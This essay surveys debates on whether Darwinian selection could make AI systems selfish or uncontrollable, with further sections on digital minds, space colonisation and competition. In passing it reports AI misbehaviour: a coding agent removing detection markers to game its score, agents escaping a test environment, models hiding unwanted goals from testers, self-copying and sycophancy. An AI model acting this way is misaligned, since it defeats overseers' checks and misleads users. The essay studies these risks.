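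On this view, a developer would retrain or discard an AI that threatened its users or ignored instructions, much as an owner would a dog that bites. Competition between developers wouldn't necessarily change that. Boudry and Friederich point out that flying has become safer even though airlines compete for customers. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. They also cite nuclear power, which became safer despite early fears that companies would cut corners to build reactors cheaply.

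The comparison with airlines works because passengers care about crashes and can easily learn about them. AI buyers may not notice a system's faults for years, and other people may suffer most of the harm. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI has many more uses than a reactor and that its inner workings are harder to understand. They reply that farmers bred animals successfully for thousands of years without knowing about genes. But breeders sometimes got results they hadn't wanted, such as poisonous potatoes.

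Domesticated AI systems aren't necessarily safe, either. Some breeders wanted vicious dogs, and an army might want lethal machines. The philosophers claim that selection will follow people's wishes, but that is reassuring only if those doing the selecting want safe systems and can recognise them.

Selfishness could be difficult to recognise if an AI understands how people are testing it. A system that wanted to survive could pretend to be obedient until its developer released it. Boudry and Friederich think this objection is close to circular, because it assumes a selfish system to explain how selfishness evolves. They add that a Darwinian explanation would require systems to become slightly more selfish over many generations without developers reversing the trend.

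Their reply doesn't cover selfishness that first appears as a by-product of training. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 candidate systems have an unwanted goal and 20 of those can hide it. Testers remove the 80 they catch, which cuts the share of bad systems from 10% to 2.2% (20 of 920). But the remaining 20 can all deceive the testers, and if developers build the next generation from them, the same tests may not work.

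### Where both sides see danger

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks on one point, that selection could make AI systems selfish, power-seeking and hard to switch off if they went feral, meaning that they reproduced without human supervision and competed for computing power and money. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos imagined an extreme version, in which millions of robots in a walled park of 10,000 square miles fight for control of a factory and the winners reproduce.

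Hendrycks thinks commercial and military rivalry could override people's preferences while people are still officially in charge, but Boudry and Friederich think systems would have to escape human control first. They suspect that even then, highly intelligent systems would plan their own evolution, though competition could still limit which plans were safe to choose.

### The 2026 exchange

*Evolvable AI*, a 2026 paper in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* by Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, examines the conditions under which AI could undergo Darwinian evolution. Müller studies the evolution of viruses, Steels is an AI researcher, and Szathmáry wrote the standard work on major transitions in evolution with Maynard Smith. The paper contrasts "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, with "ecosystem" scenarios, in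 which selection arises in an open environment that nobody controls.

Tierra, a program from the early 1990s, runs small programs that copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, with no breeder choosing which ones reproduce. Parasites evolved that used other programs' copying instructions, and then programs evolved that exploited the parasites. Nobody had chosen parasitism as a goal, but Tierra's programs have always remained inside a computer that people control.

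Müller and his co-authors think some current research is moving towards the ecosystem scenario. Boudry disagreed in his essay *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, which Quillette published in May 2026. In the version on his own site, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he answers their objections to the comparison with domestication.

One objection is that farmers don't breed cows for intelligence, whereas developers select AI for abilities that could let it escape control. Boudry answers that chess programs became far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. But a chess program doesn't know that it is a program or that someone can switch it off, and he and Friederich had themselves written that developers would have strong incentives to build systems that understand their own situation. The chess example shows that skill alone doesn't produce a wish to dominate, but it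 is weak evidence about more general systems.

Another objection is that nobody is in charge of the whole process. Anyone can modify a model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. A company may select for obedience, but a social media platform may then select for whatever holds people's attention, and criminals for skill at evading filters. Boudry replies that thousands of independent breeders also created today's dog breeds, and that the differing tastes of the people selecting AI systems make it less likely that the systems will all become alike. If a platform chooses an addictive AI, he blames the company's desire for profit, as he would blame a tobacco company for an addictive cigarette.

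This answers the charge that selection has become blind, but much of Hendrycks's practical concern remains. People who want to reduce harm from cigarettes can blame companies, but they still have to deal with the competition that rewards addictive products. AI systems can also converge despite buyers' differing tastes if several buyers want the same thing. For example, advertisers, game makers and companion apps all benefit from users who find it hard to stop.

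Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answered that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because people can select complex systems only by their visible behaviour. Testers may therefore miss rare but disastrous failures. If a system fails badly once in a million tasks, testers who try 10,000 tasks have only about a 1% chance of seeing a failure. If customers use the system for 100 million tasks, it will fail badly about 100 times. Müller and colleagues also cited reports that AI systems have copied themselves without explicit instructions. They didn't regard this copying as evolution, but thought it could make evolution possible.

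Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that people have always chosen which animals to breed by their visible traits. He also rejects the claim that language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, already deceive people. In biology, deception benefits the deceptive animal or its genes, as when a harmless moth survives to breed because it looks dangerous. Boudry argues that a language model's spread doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone, so it has only learned to imitate deceptive people.

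Both sides think nobody should release self-replicating AI into the wild. Boudry expects some AI to go feral eventually, but compares it to computer viruses, which defenders have kept in check for decades. Müller and colleagues warn that imperfect countermeasures would leave the most resistant systems to multiply, as antibiotics do with bacteria. Boudry agrees but expects a long contest, since parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. He concedes that humans helped drive many large animals to extinction. A reader of his first essay added that feral dogs still wag their tails and are less hostile to people than wolves, so feral AI might also keep some traits its developers bred into it. Presumably those traits would last only as long as they didn't hinder reproduction.

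### Who decides which models get copied?

The largest population of AI models that outsiders can study is on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), Benjamin Laufer, Hamidah Oderinwale and Jon Kleinberg examined 1.86 million models there and traced which had descended from which. Models in the same family resembled each other, so these models do inherit traits.

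But two models modified from the same parent tended to resemble each other more than either resembled the parent. Random mutation would produce the opposite pattern. If two offspring each changed five of their parent's 100 traits at random, each would differ from the parent in five traits, but usually from the other in nine or ten. The offspring can be more like each other than like their parent only if developers keep making the same changes. This is strong evidence that people direct the variation, as Boudry and Friederich say. It also shows that many separate developers are pushing models in the same direction, which weakens Boudry's argument that having many breeders prevents convergence.

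Descent of this kind is less common in some fields. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* found that developers had built 253 of 1,196 recent biology models, about one in five, by further training an existing one. The others may still have inherited designs or data, but that is much harder to trace.

Companies decide whether to release the biggest commercial models, how many copies of each to run and when to withdraw them, so these models don't spread by themselves. Customers influence those decisions, though, and sometimes reward traits that the developer didn't intend.

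In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the model began to flatter users and encourage bad ideas. OpenAI later said it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. Users in small trials had seemed to like the new version, and the company released it even though some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it.

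Hendrycks predicted something close to this in 2023, when he warned that training could reward models for telling users what they want to hear. The episode also counts against Boudry's claim that a model's spread never depends on misleading people, since users had rated false reassurance highly and OpenAI had trained the model on those ratings. But OpenAI noticed the problem and reversed it within days, as Boudry and Friederich would expect a breeder to do.

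Less obvious flattery may be harder to remove. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, those who received flattering answers about personal conflicts became less willing to make peace with the other person. They also rated the answers more highly and were more willing to use the model again. A company that removed all flattery might therefore lose customers to one that kept some.

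Users can also keep a model in service. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, but many people had become attached to it, and within days the company restored it for paying customers. The decision was still OpenAI's, and it withdrew the model from ChatGPT in February 2026. Hendrycks had suggested that AI systems could survive by making people depend on them. Users' attachment seems to have kept GPT-4o available for another six months, though nobody has shown that the model was trying to survive.

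### Evolutionary search

Some researchers use variation and selection deliberately. In 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, in which language models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score the results, and the best versions are changed again. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best general method, which dated from 1969. It also cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by about 1%, so an AI system slightly improved how people make its successors.

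The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues described in 2025, applies the same approach to the agents that write programs. It keeps an archive of coding agents, picks one, has a language model produce a modified version and tests it. Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score on a set of real software bugs rose from 20% to 50%. Müller and colleagues cite it as a move towards the ecosystem scenario. Boudry objects that people chose the tests and that no agent reproduced outside the experiment, which makes it a clear case of breeding.

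He is right about who controlled reproduction, but breeding still produced something the breeders didn't want. In a separate experiment, the researchers asked the system to stop its agents from claiming to have used software tools when they hadn't. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers used to detect false claims, although they had told it not to. They caught this by reading the record of its changes, and would have selected that agent if they had relied only on the scores.

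A reader of Boudry's second essay cited a more alarming case from July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The incident shows that developers can temporarily lose control of agents. It would be an example of evolution only if those agents also left modified successors that spread because of their differences.

### Cooperation across generations

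Other experiments have tested whether selection favours cooperation among language-model agents. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had agents play a game in which each donor chose how much to give away and the recipient got twice that amount. Donors could see how recipients had behaved recently. After each generation, the richer half of the agents survived, and new agents read the survivors' strategies before devising their own. This continued for ten generations.

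The results depended heavily on the underlying model. Groups based on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet became much more cooperative and ended up richest. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash did less well, and OpenAI's GPT-4o came last. Letting agents spend resources to punish one another helped the Claude groups further but not the others. Even groups based on the same model sometimes turned out differently, so chance early in a run may have had lasting effects.

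Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, had models from the same three companies play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which more successful players became more common. Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents and punished defectors. OpenAI's models usually cooperated, which was disastrous for them when the other players were hostile. Claude was the most willing to cooperate again after an opponent exploited it.

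Selection can therefore favour cooperative AI agents or remove them, as game theory predicts. The companies have since replaced all these models, so the rankings matter less than how much the societies differed under the same rules. Selection acted on dispositions that the agents had gained from training by people, which supports the comparison with domestication.

Neither experiment tests Hendrycks's main worry, because every player could both give and receive help. A better test would include some players who can receive help but not give it. If agents stopped helping those players over the generations but kept helping one another, that would be evidence for his view that cooperation among AI systems won't extend to people.

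### What would count as evidence for each side

An AI that lies in a test doesn't settle whether today's AI systems are evolving by natural selection, because it may have learned to lie from human writing. To settle that, we would need to know whether selection is making such behaviour more common.

Hendrycks's view would gain support if flattery, concealment or resistance to being switched off became more common from one release to the next despite developers' efforts to remove them. It would gain more if companies that removed those traits lost customers to companies that didn't. The comparison with domestication would gain support if such traits kept declining, including in tests that AI systems couldn't recognise as tests, and if companies with poor safety records lost business as Pan Am did.

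For Müller and his co-authors, the important evidence would be a population of AI systems that no longer needed people to reproduce. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking for five properties:

- The system can create new copies or instances of itself.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one version to the next.
- It can vary them, for example by rewriting its own code.
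- Something rewards some variants over others, such as test scores, popularity or success at avoiding detection.
- It has access to the outside world, for instance through a web browser or rented computers.

The Darwin Gödel Machine has the middle three, and it creates new agents only inside an experiment that its makers can stop. Rana and Singh want developers to record each system's ancestry, which would also make it possible to measure selection directly. If a company tried to delete a line of AI agents but modified descendants kept spreading because they were better at avoiding deletion, even Boudry would presumably agree that those agents had gone feral.

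## What would unrestrained competition favour among advanced agents?

Nobody can yet observe what selection would favour if digital minds escaped human control, or if competition forced the people in charge of them to take every advantage. Forecasters therefore reason from the resources these minds would need to copy themselves, trade and travel. Some expect a rich society in which nobody is conscious, and others expect poor workers who are fairly content.

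### The mindless outsourcers

In one of Bostrom's scenarios, uploads have learned to separate their mental abilities into modules. An upload that rarely does accounts has little reason to keep its own arithmetic module when it can rent a better one for an hour. Next it might hire a language module to put its thoughts into words, and then an executive module to scan its goals and manage its affairs. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more partners and so earn more. Some uploads still prefer to do everything themselves, but they are less efficient, so the others outcompete them.

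Eventually there might be no complete minds left. Bostrom imagines a society with great wealth and structures far more intricate than a human brain, but nobody whose welfare matters. He compares these structures to corporations, which are complex and can do clever things, although most people doubt that a corporation feels anything beyond what its employees feel.

The scenario assumes that splitting minds up is more efficient than keeping them whole. In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist when they could buy every service on the market, and answered that dealing with outsiders has its own costs. Suppose an upload needs 60 minutes for a task that a specialised module can do in 10. If explaining the task takes 20 minutes, outsourcing saves time, but if explaining takes 55, the upload should do the task itself. Bostrom accepts that the most efficient unit might be about the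 size of a human mind, because an arithmetic module may have to be tailored to a particular language module. He sees no reason to be confident of this, since human minds may be the best design only for brains made of neurons.

The scenario also assumes that groups of modules aren't conscious, and no theory of consciousness is well enough established to settle that. The human brain has specialised parts too, so a tightly connected group of modules might also be conscious. The scenario seems possible, but it's very hard to say how likely it is.

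### All work and no fun

In Bostrom's other scenario, minds stay conscious but stop enjoying themselves. People value humour, love, games, dancing and conversation for their own sake, and evolved this taste because it helped their ancestors leave descendants. In a future economy, the fittest minds might be those that did nothing except drab, repetitive work to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. This assumes that enjoyment wouldn't improve their work enough to make up for the time it took.

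Rest and play often make humans more productive. Rested workers make fewer mistakes, and children learn a great deal by playing. But digital minds might not need rest. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, points out that an owner could save an emulation at its most alert and start every job from that saved copy. If the emulation were saved just after a holiday, each copy would remember that holiday and start work rested.

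Competition might preserve curiosity and some of the pleasure of research, because a mind that explores only where it expects a profit will miss discoveries that nobody expected. The dullest work is also usually the easiest to automate with simple software, which could leave conscious minds either without jobs or with the more interesting ones.

### Would play and art survive as signals?

Many activities that people enjoy look useless, but they predate modern wealth. Biologists explain some of them as costly signalling. A peacock's tail is a burden that only a healthy peacock can carry, so peahens that prefer large tails get healthy mates. Jokes, music and expensive parties may advertise intelligence or wealth in a similar way. If advanced agents also needed to show qualities that others couldn't see directly, competition might preserve art and play.

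A reliable signal must be worth sending only for those who have the quality it signals. Suppose winning a contract brings 10 units of resources, and composing a symphony uses 4 units for a capable mind and 12 for an incapable one. Only capable minds will compose, so a client who hears a symphony can trust the composer's ability.

Bostrom doesn't rule this out, but he gives three reasons for doubt:

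- Many displays in nature exist to attract mates, and minds that reproduce by copying don't need mates.
- Advanced agents may have cheaper ways to prove their qualities. Lenders already look at a borrower's bank statements rather than his watch, and auditors might one day inspect a mind directly. If an audit cost 1 unit, capable minds would stop composing symphonies to win contracts.
- Costly signals aren't always worth having. In the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl, in the American Northwest, rival chiefs publicly destroyed vast amounts of wealth.

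The point about mates is probably the weakest, because displays can also win allies and customers. Bostrom quotes a writer who counts Moon landings as contests for prestige between nations. The point about auditing is much stronger, but it requires agents to let others look inside them. An agent with secrets to protect might still prefer to show its abilities through a display, such as writing a symphony.

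### Extinction or a shrinking share

Bostrom calls agents eudaemonic if they remain conscious and keep doing things for their own sake. They might gradually lose everything they own to competitors and die out. Or they might survive indefinitely, perhaps in the same numbers, while their share of the population and its wealth keeps shrinking.

Suppose eudaemonic agents keep one star system in a galaxy of 100 billion stars, while agents that care only about fitness settle the rest. Nobody has taken anything from the eudaemonic agents, but Bostrom would still call this a disaster, because the other agents have used up resources that could have supported an enormous number of worthwhile lives. Someone who cares mainly about whether existing people and their descendants live well might consider it a success.

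Even on Bostrom's view, eudaemonic agents could become richer while their share of the economy fell. If robots without feelings made the economy a thousand times larger and the eudaemonic agents' share fell from 100% to 1%, those agents would have ten times as much as before. But he doubts that they could protect their property forever from much more powerful neighbours.

Eudaemonic agents could also disappear without anyone robbing or outnumbering them. If they foresaw that they would fall behind, they might give up their hobbies in advance to stay competitive. The same individuals would still exist, but without the activities that made their lives worth preserving. Bostrom notes that this could produce the same results as selection, but much sooner.

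### Superorganisms

Shulman asks how competition would affect relations between copies of the same mind. He calls a group of related emulations a superorganism if its members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims, roughly as worker bees do. Selection can favour such sacrifices among exact copies, as it does among relatives, if the lineage gains from them.

Human workers get tired, bored and distracted, and they sleep for a third of the day. An owner who started each job from a saved copy of a digital mind and deleted it afterwards would always have a worker at its best. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than an hour. If each job took an hour, a single computer would run and delete 8,760 copies a year. Minds that cared about their own survival would try to escape.

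Deletion would also make experiments much easier. An owner could teach each of a thousand copies in a different way, use the best student as the template for the next generation and delete the rest. Engineers could alter the emulation software to imitate the effects of drugs or surgery. Shulman expects most such changes to damage the mind, but a few might improve it, and a lineage could accumulate the improvements.

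Frequent deletion would also help keep copies loyal. Engineers could test a saved mind exhaustively in staged situations, then run billions of copies and delete each one before its experiences changed its values. A lineage like this could staff an army with soldiers who all had the same motives. It could also protect its trade secrets without relying on courts, and limit its own numbers so it didn't drive down the price of its labour.

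In a market where ordinary emulations earn only enough to pay for their computers, even a small advantage would be decisive. Suppose an hour of computing rents for $1 and an ordinary emulation earns $1 in that hour. A superorganism that earns $2 in the same hour can offer $1.50 for the computer and still profit. The ordinary emulation can then no longer afford to run. A government could forbid this, but a country that allowed it might grow so much faster that the others would have to follow. Shulman thinks only a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, could prevent this.

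He also imagines a war between a country of superorganisms and a country of individuals who care about their own survival. Either could destroy the other by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's inhabitants. That would deter the individuals, but the superorganisms could replace their dead as soon as they had built new computers from the spoils, so to them the losses would be like an ordinary day's deletions. The example assumes that the individuals have no backups they would count as themselves. If they did, retaliation might not deter them either.

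Some people may already be willing to accept the deletion of copies of themselves. In a survey that Shulman cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical copy elsewhere. Someone who holds this view might regard the deletion of a copy made last night as no worse than forgetting an evening. Others might accept deletion for the sake of a cause, as soldiers accept the risk of death.

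The survey is weak evidence, as Shulman partly acknowledges, because it asked about a person's future self rather than about copies living side by side. People may also feel differently when they are about to be deleted. But selection could start with only a few willing minds, so these weaknesses don't matter much.

Perhaps more importantly, an owner could get many of the same benefits without deleting copies. Storing a mind would probably cost much less than running it, so the owner could archive each copy at the end of its shift. A mind that hoped to run again one day might agree to this even if it had no devotion to its lineage. Ordinary selfish minds could then match much of a superorganism's productivity.

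Resetting a copy also erases what it has learned, so Shulman suggests saving new versions after training, though those versions could also preserve changes in values. A copy that learned to avoid deletion and multiply could spread through a superorganism much as cancer spreads through a body. It would have little time to do this in an hour, but an outsider who could corrupt one copy could probably corrupt them all.

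### The Age of Em

Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a society of emulations, or "ems", in much more detail. He assumes that people learn to copy brains before they can build equally capable AI in any other way, and long before they understand brains well enough to redesign them. Ems would therefore have recognisably human minds, and Hanson applies fairly standard economics and social science to them.

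Copying drives down ems' wages. Suppose an em can earn $50 an hour and the computer it runs on rents for $1. Another copy would make a profit of $49 an hour, so somebody makes one. Each new copy competes for the available work, and copying continues until the hourly wage falls close to the computer's rent. A human couldn't live on that wage, because food and housing would cost far more, so Hanson expects humans to depend on investments. He explains in *Long Views Are Competitive* that because ems are poor, he could describe much of their behaviour without knowing what they want.

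Most ems in the book are copies of fewer than a thousand unusually productive people, and they spend most of their waking time at work. Hanson nevertheless expects most of them to find their lives worth living. Ems needn't suffer from hunger or disease, beautiful virtual surroundings would cost little, and employers would prefer to copy people who like working. He also notes that most humans in history lived near subsistence and seem to have valued their lives. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) had similarly judged that descendants who settle space could find value, nobility and happiness in lives as tough as those of most wild animals.

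The psychiatrist Scott Alexander reviewed the book in 2016 and doubted that ems would stay so human. If employers could alter minds, competition would push them to remove whatever didn't help with the work, resulting in the scenarios Bostrom described. The economist Bryan Caplan objected that employers would choose the most docile minds, so ems might resemble slaves more than employees.

Asking ems how good their lives were would also be unreliable. If employers stopped copying the ones that complained, nearly all the remaining ems might say they were happy. They could be telling the truth, since some people love their work, but an outsider couldn't easily distinguish a contented population from one that had learned not to complain.

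Shulman's superorganisms pose another problem for the wage argument. If a few lineages did most of the work and each limited its own copying, wages could stay well above the cost of a computer. This would last only until a lineage that was almost as productive undercut them.

Both writers assumed that brain emulation would transform the economy, but AI has so far advanced without anyone copying a human brain. This makes Hanson's human-like workers less likely. His argument about wages still applies to other digital minds if they work for pay and anyone can copy them.

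### Burning the cosmic commons

If digital minds could leave the solar system, they could also compete for other stars, not just for computers. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models a wave of colonists spreading outwards from star to star. A "seed" lands at an "oasis", such as a star, builds up industry there and launches new seeds. Colonists choose where to land, how long to stay, how many seeds to launch, how fast and how far to send them, and how well to protect them against dust and radiation. Staying longer lets colonists build more seeds but delays their launch. Faster seeds arrive sooner, but they require more resources and suffer more damage in collisions.

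In the model, nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, so whoever arrives first gets it. In a simplified example, seeds travel ten light-years at half the speed of light, one seed in 100 survives, and a colony can launch ten times as many seeds for every three years it waits.

| Years at each oasis | Seeds launched | Average survivors | Years per generation | Time to cross 10,000 light-years |
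|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 0.1 | 24 | dies out |
| 7 | 100 | 1 | 27 | 27,000 years |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10 | 30 | 30,000 years |

Colonists who wait ten years multiply tenfold in each generation while there is room. But after 10,000 light-years they are 3,000 years behind the leaders, and others have taken the best oases. Colonists who wait only four years don't leave enough survivors to continue. Those who wait seven years therefore lead the expansion, and each of their colonies produces just one surviving colony on average.

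Hanson proves a general version of this result. Colonists at the front act as if they were maximising x/T, where x is the distance from one colony to the next and T is the time between landings, subject to N/A being at least 1. Here N is the number of seeds a colony launches and A is the number it has to launch for one to survive. If N/A stayed above 1, colonists could lose some of their descendants and still replace themselves, so some could leave earlier or fly farther and become the new front.

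Tough seeds are very valuable in the model. Suppose only one seed in a trillion survives a crossing, and the danger is the same in every light-year. Halving that danger raises the chance of survival to one in a million, the square root of the original chance. A million of the tougher seeds would then produce as many survivors, on average, as a trillion of the ordinary ones.

After enough generations, the colonists at the front value whatever keeps them there. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls such values locust-like. Colonists who fall behind keep these values, so they hurry to catch up and don't stay to build anything lasting.

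In Hanson's model, colonists burn only the resources that support rapid growth. Collecting most of a star's light or mining the star itself might take too long. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that turns the kindling to ash and leaves the slow-burning trunks. He wanted partly to explain how colonists could have passed through our region long ago and left so much starlight and matter unused. He doesn't calculate what percentage they would burn, because that depends on how much of the universe can support rapid growth.

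Slower colonists might use what the first wave left. A second wave that started from the same place and moved at 79% of the first wave's speed would cover about half the volume, because 0.79³ is about 0.49.

In his 2008 version, Hanson also considered colonists who stay put. A lineage could leave behind a few members, who could repopulate the whole region, without losing much speed. He assumed that invading a settled oasis would use more resources than it gained, so these settlers could hold their territory for a very long time. Regions behind the front would then be "lively and full", and their character would depend on what the settlers wanted. If so, the race for the frontier might waste much less than the phrase "burning the commons" suggests.

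The model makes several strong assumptions: light speed limits travel, technology has stopped improving, and resources used to launch seeds can't quickly serve another purpose. It also assumes that colonists differ in their preferences and pass them on, and that no authority can control the front. Hanson estimated at least a 5% chance that such a set of assumptions would apply well to at least 5% of our descendants in a million years.

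Hanson's result also depends on short journeys, because selection needs many generations. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, considered probes that could fly directly to distant galaxies, which would leave far fewer generations for selection to act on. He also found that extra energy soon buys very little speed. The energy needed to accelerate a probe of mass m is

(γ − 1)mc²,

where c is the speed of light and γ rises without limit as the probe approaches that speed. A probe with γ = 2 travels at 87% of the speed of light, and one with γ = 10 travels at 99.5%. The faster probe takes nine times as much energy but flies only 15% faster. Dust and radiation limit speed too. Sandberg concluded that colonists would spend only a tiny fraction of the resources within their reach on speed.

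He allowed for some exceptions. Rivals that had already reached the maximum practical speed might launch huge numbers of probes, each with a small chance of arriving first. Settlers also couldn't enforce agreements over long distances, so those who set out without good rules might still waste a great deal. Sandberg notes that using resources too early, instead of saving them for the far future, could reduce their value by a factor of 10³⁰.

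### What attitude to risk would win?

Selection on colonists changes what they want as well as what they do, and the same could happen to agents that never leave home. Suppose two agents each start with $100 and can repeatedly bet on heads with a coin that comes up heads 60% of the time. A winning bet gains the amount staked, and a losing bet loses it. One agent stakes 20% of its wealth every round, and the other stakes 50%.

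| Stake | Expected change per round | Typical change per round | Wealth after 60 wins and 40 losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +4% | +2.0% | $749 |
| 50% | +10% | −3.3% | $3.34 |

The bold agent has the higher expected return, but its wealth almost surely shrinks towards nothing if it keeps playing. One win and one loss turn $100 into $75, much as a good year and a bad year shrank the variant in the earlier example despite its higher average growth. The expected return is high only because a few very lucky agents become extremely rich. About 24% of bold agents are ahead of where they started after 100 rounds, and about one in forty are after 1,000 rounds.

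The best stake for long-run growth follows from maximising the expected logarithm of wealth. For a stake f, that is

0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f),

which is highest at f = 0.2. At stakes above about 39%, it is negative and wealth tends to shrink. In *Evolution and Market Behavior* (1992), the economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley showed that markets can select for this way of investing. Among investors who save the same proportion of their wealth, those who maximise its expected logarithm eventually own nearly everything. An investor with a greater taste for risk may be acting perfectly rationally and still disappear from the market.

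The argument assumes that each bet affects the agent's whole fortune. Suppose instead that a lineage has a million copies that each bet on a separate coin and share their winnings after every round. About 60% of the copies win each time, so if each stakes half its wealth, the lineage grows by about 10% a round. A lineage whose copies stake 20% grows by about 4% and falls behind.

This is why Hanson expected colonists to be almost indifferent to the risk of losing any one seed. He thought they were less likely to be indifferent to dangers that could strike a whole region at once, such as a gamma-ray burst. Selection could therefore produce agents that readily risk individual copies but are careful not to risk the whole lineage.

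Caution also takes time to become an advantage. If 1,000 separate agents each stake half their wealth every round for 100 rounds, there is about a 70% chance that at least one of them wins 75 times or more and ends up with at least $48 million. A thousand agents that stake 20% would expect to have about $5 million in total. If the competition ended there, perhaps because the richest agent could shut out the others, the winner would probably be a gambler. Hanson's later work describes something similar in space, where colonists who have fallen behind the front are willing to risk going slower for a chance to go much faster.

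### Would selection favour patience?

Agents that save more will usually outgrow those that spend, and small differences in growth add up over centuries. Blume and Easley (2006) found that patience can matter more than attitudes to risk. When traders can choose how much to save and insure against every possible outcome, the survivors are those with the right combination of patience and accurate beliefs.

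Human patience may be a product of selection. Rogers, in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, calculated that if it is, the long-term real interest rate should be ln(2) per generation, or about 2% a year. At that rate, a benefit one generation from now is worth half as much as the same benefit today. Roughly, this is because a child inherits only half of each parent's genes, so a parent who gives up a benefit to save for a child breaks even only if the child gets twice as much. A digital copy would inherit everything from its original and needn't grow old, so selection might make digital minds much more patient than people.

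Hanson's frontier colonists have infinite patience for investments whose returns keep up with the colonization wave, but they place less value on returns that arrive too late to help them stay near the front. They can therefore plan for thousands of generations and still abandon an oasis as soon as its growth slows.

If selection made patience widespread, any one agent would find it harder to influence the distant future, because many others would be saving for it too and might want very different things. *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*, a post on Overcoming Bias, describes a contrasting assumption, common among altruists, that few others care much about the distant future.

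Selection favours saving only while savings earn a return and their owner can keep them. If an agent earns 5% a year but has a 10% chance each year of losing everything to a thief, its expected wealth falls by 5.5% a year. It would do better to turn its wealth into copies or ships before it is stolen.

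## Would agents with good values be outcompeted?

Hanson's colonists and Bostrom's mindless outsourcers win by giving up things that most people care about. In *Can goodness compete?*, a July 2025 talk, Carlsmith asked whether competition has to turn out this way. He uses "goodness" to mean things such as consciousness, pleasure, beauty, leisure, concern for the weak and time to reflect on what is good. Competition rewards power, which isn't the same as goodness, so whoever trades some goodness for power may be more likely to win. Carlsmith admits that this is more of a mood than an argument, and he spends much of the talk separating the different worries it combines.

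### Labour, values and goodness

Carlsmith thinks human labour clearly can't compete in the long run, because AI will eventually do almost every job more efficiently. He points out that the lasting demand some people expect for human priests and poets assumes human customers who still have money. Keeping human labour important forever would require severe limits on competition, which he doesn't favour.

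Human values could still compete even if human workers couldn't. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, the guard does the work in service of the parents' values, and the children benefit. Likewise, a person might own an advanced AI system that earns money, fights off threats and brings back resources for the person to spend. The owner's slowness wouldn't matter much, because the owner wouldn't be doing the work. Carlsmith has many doubts about this picture, but he grants it to see what problems would remain.

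One obstacle is alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. Goodness may be harder to specify than something easily measured, such as website clicks, so people who want good outcomes might have to spend more to train their systems. Better engineering could reduce that cost.

But good values can also be a disadvantage because of their content. Suppose two firms have perfectly obedient AI systems. One firm tells its system to make money, and the other tells its system to make money without lying. The second system has fewer options. Human values aren't all good, and a perfectly obedient system could serve a cruel owner as well as a kind one. Carlsmith is mainly interested in whether good values would be a disadvantage even if engineers had solved alignment.

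### Waste that nobody wants

Scott Alexander's 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch* uses Moloch, an ancient god associated with child sacrifice, as a name for competition that makes people sacrifice what they value. Carlsmith thinks the essay doesn't distinguish clearly enough between two problems that have different solutions. Two of Alexander's examples show the difference.

In the first, a thousand fish farms share a lake. Each could earn $1,000 a month, but each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so they all earn nothing. A filter that removes a farm's waste costs $300 a month to run, and if every farm uses one, they earn $700 each. A farmer who turns his filter off then earns $999 while the others earn $699. If every farmer does the same, they all earn nothing again.

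This is negative-sum competition, and every farmer would be better off with an enforced rule that everyone must use a filter. Arms races often work the same way. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about such cases, because nobody wants the waste and because better technology may make it easier to sign agreements that can't be broken.

Alexander's other example is an island crowded with rats that like to make art. One sect gives up art to spend more time looking for food. Slightly fewer of its members die in each generation, so the sect grows until no rat on the island makes art. If the sect's members never cared about art, they lose nothing when it disappears and would gain nothing from a treaty to protect it. The artistic rats can still stop the sect from growing, or they can give up art themselves.

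Setting a good example doesn't help with an agent that simply wants something incompatible with what you want. Carlsmith compares cooperating with such an agent to cooperating with a leopard. A fish farmer who keeps his filter on, by contrast, may persuade other farmers to do the same, since they want clean water too.

### The case that good values lose almost nothing

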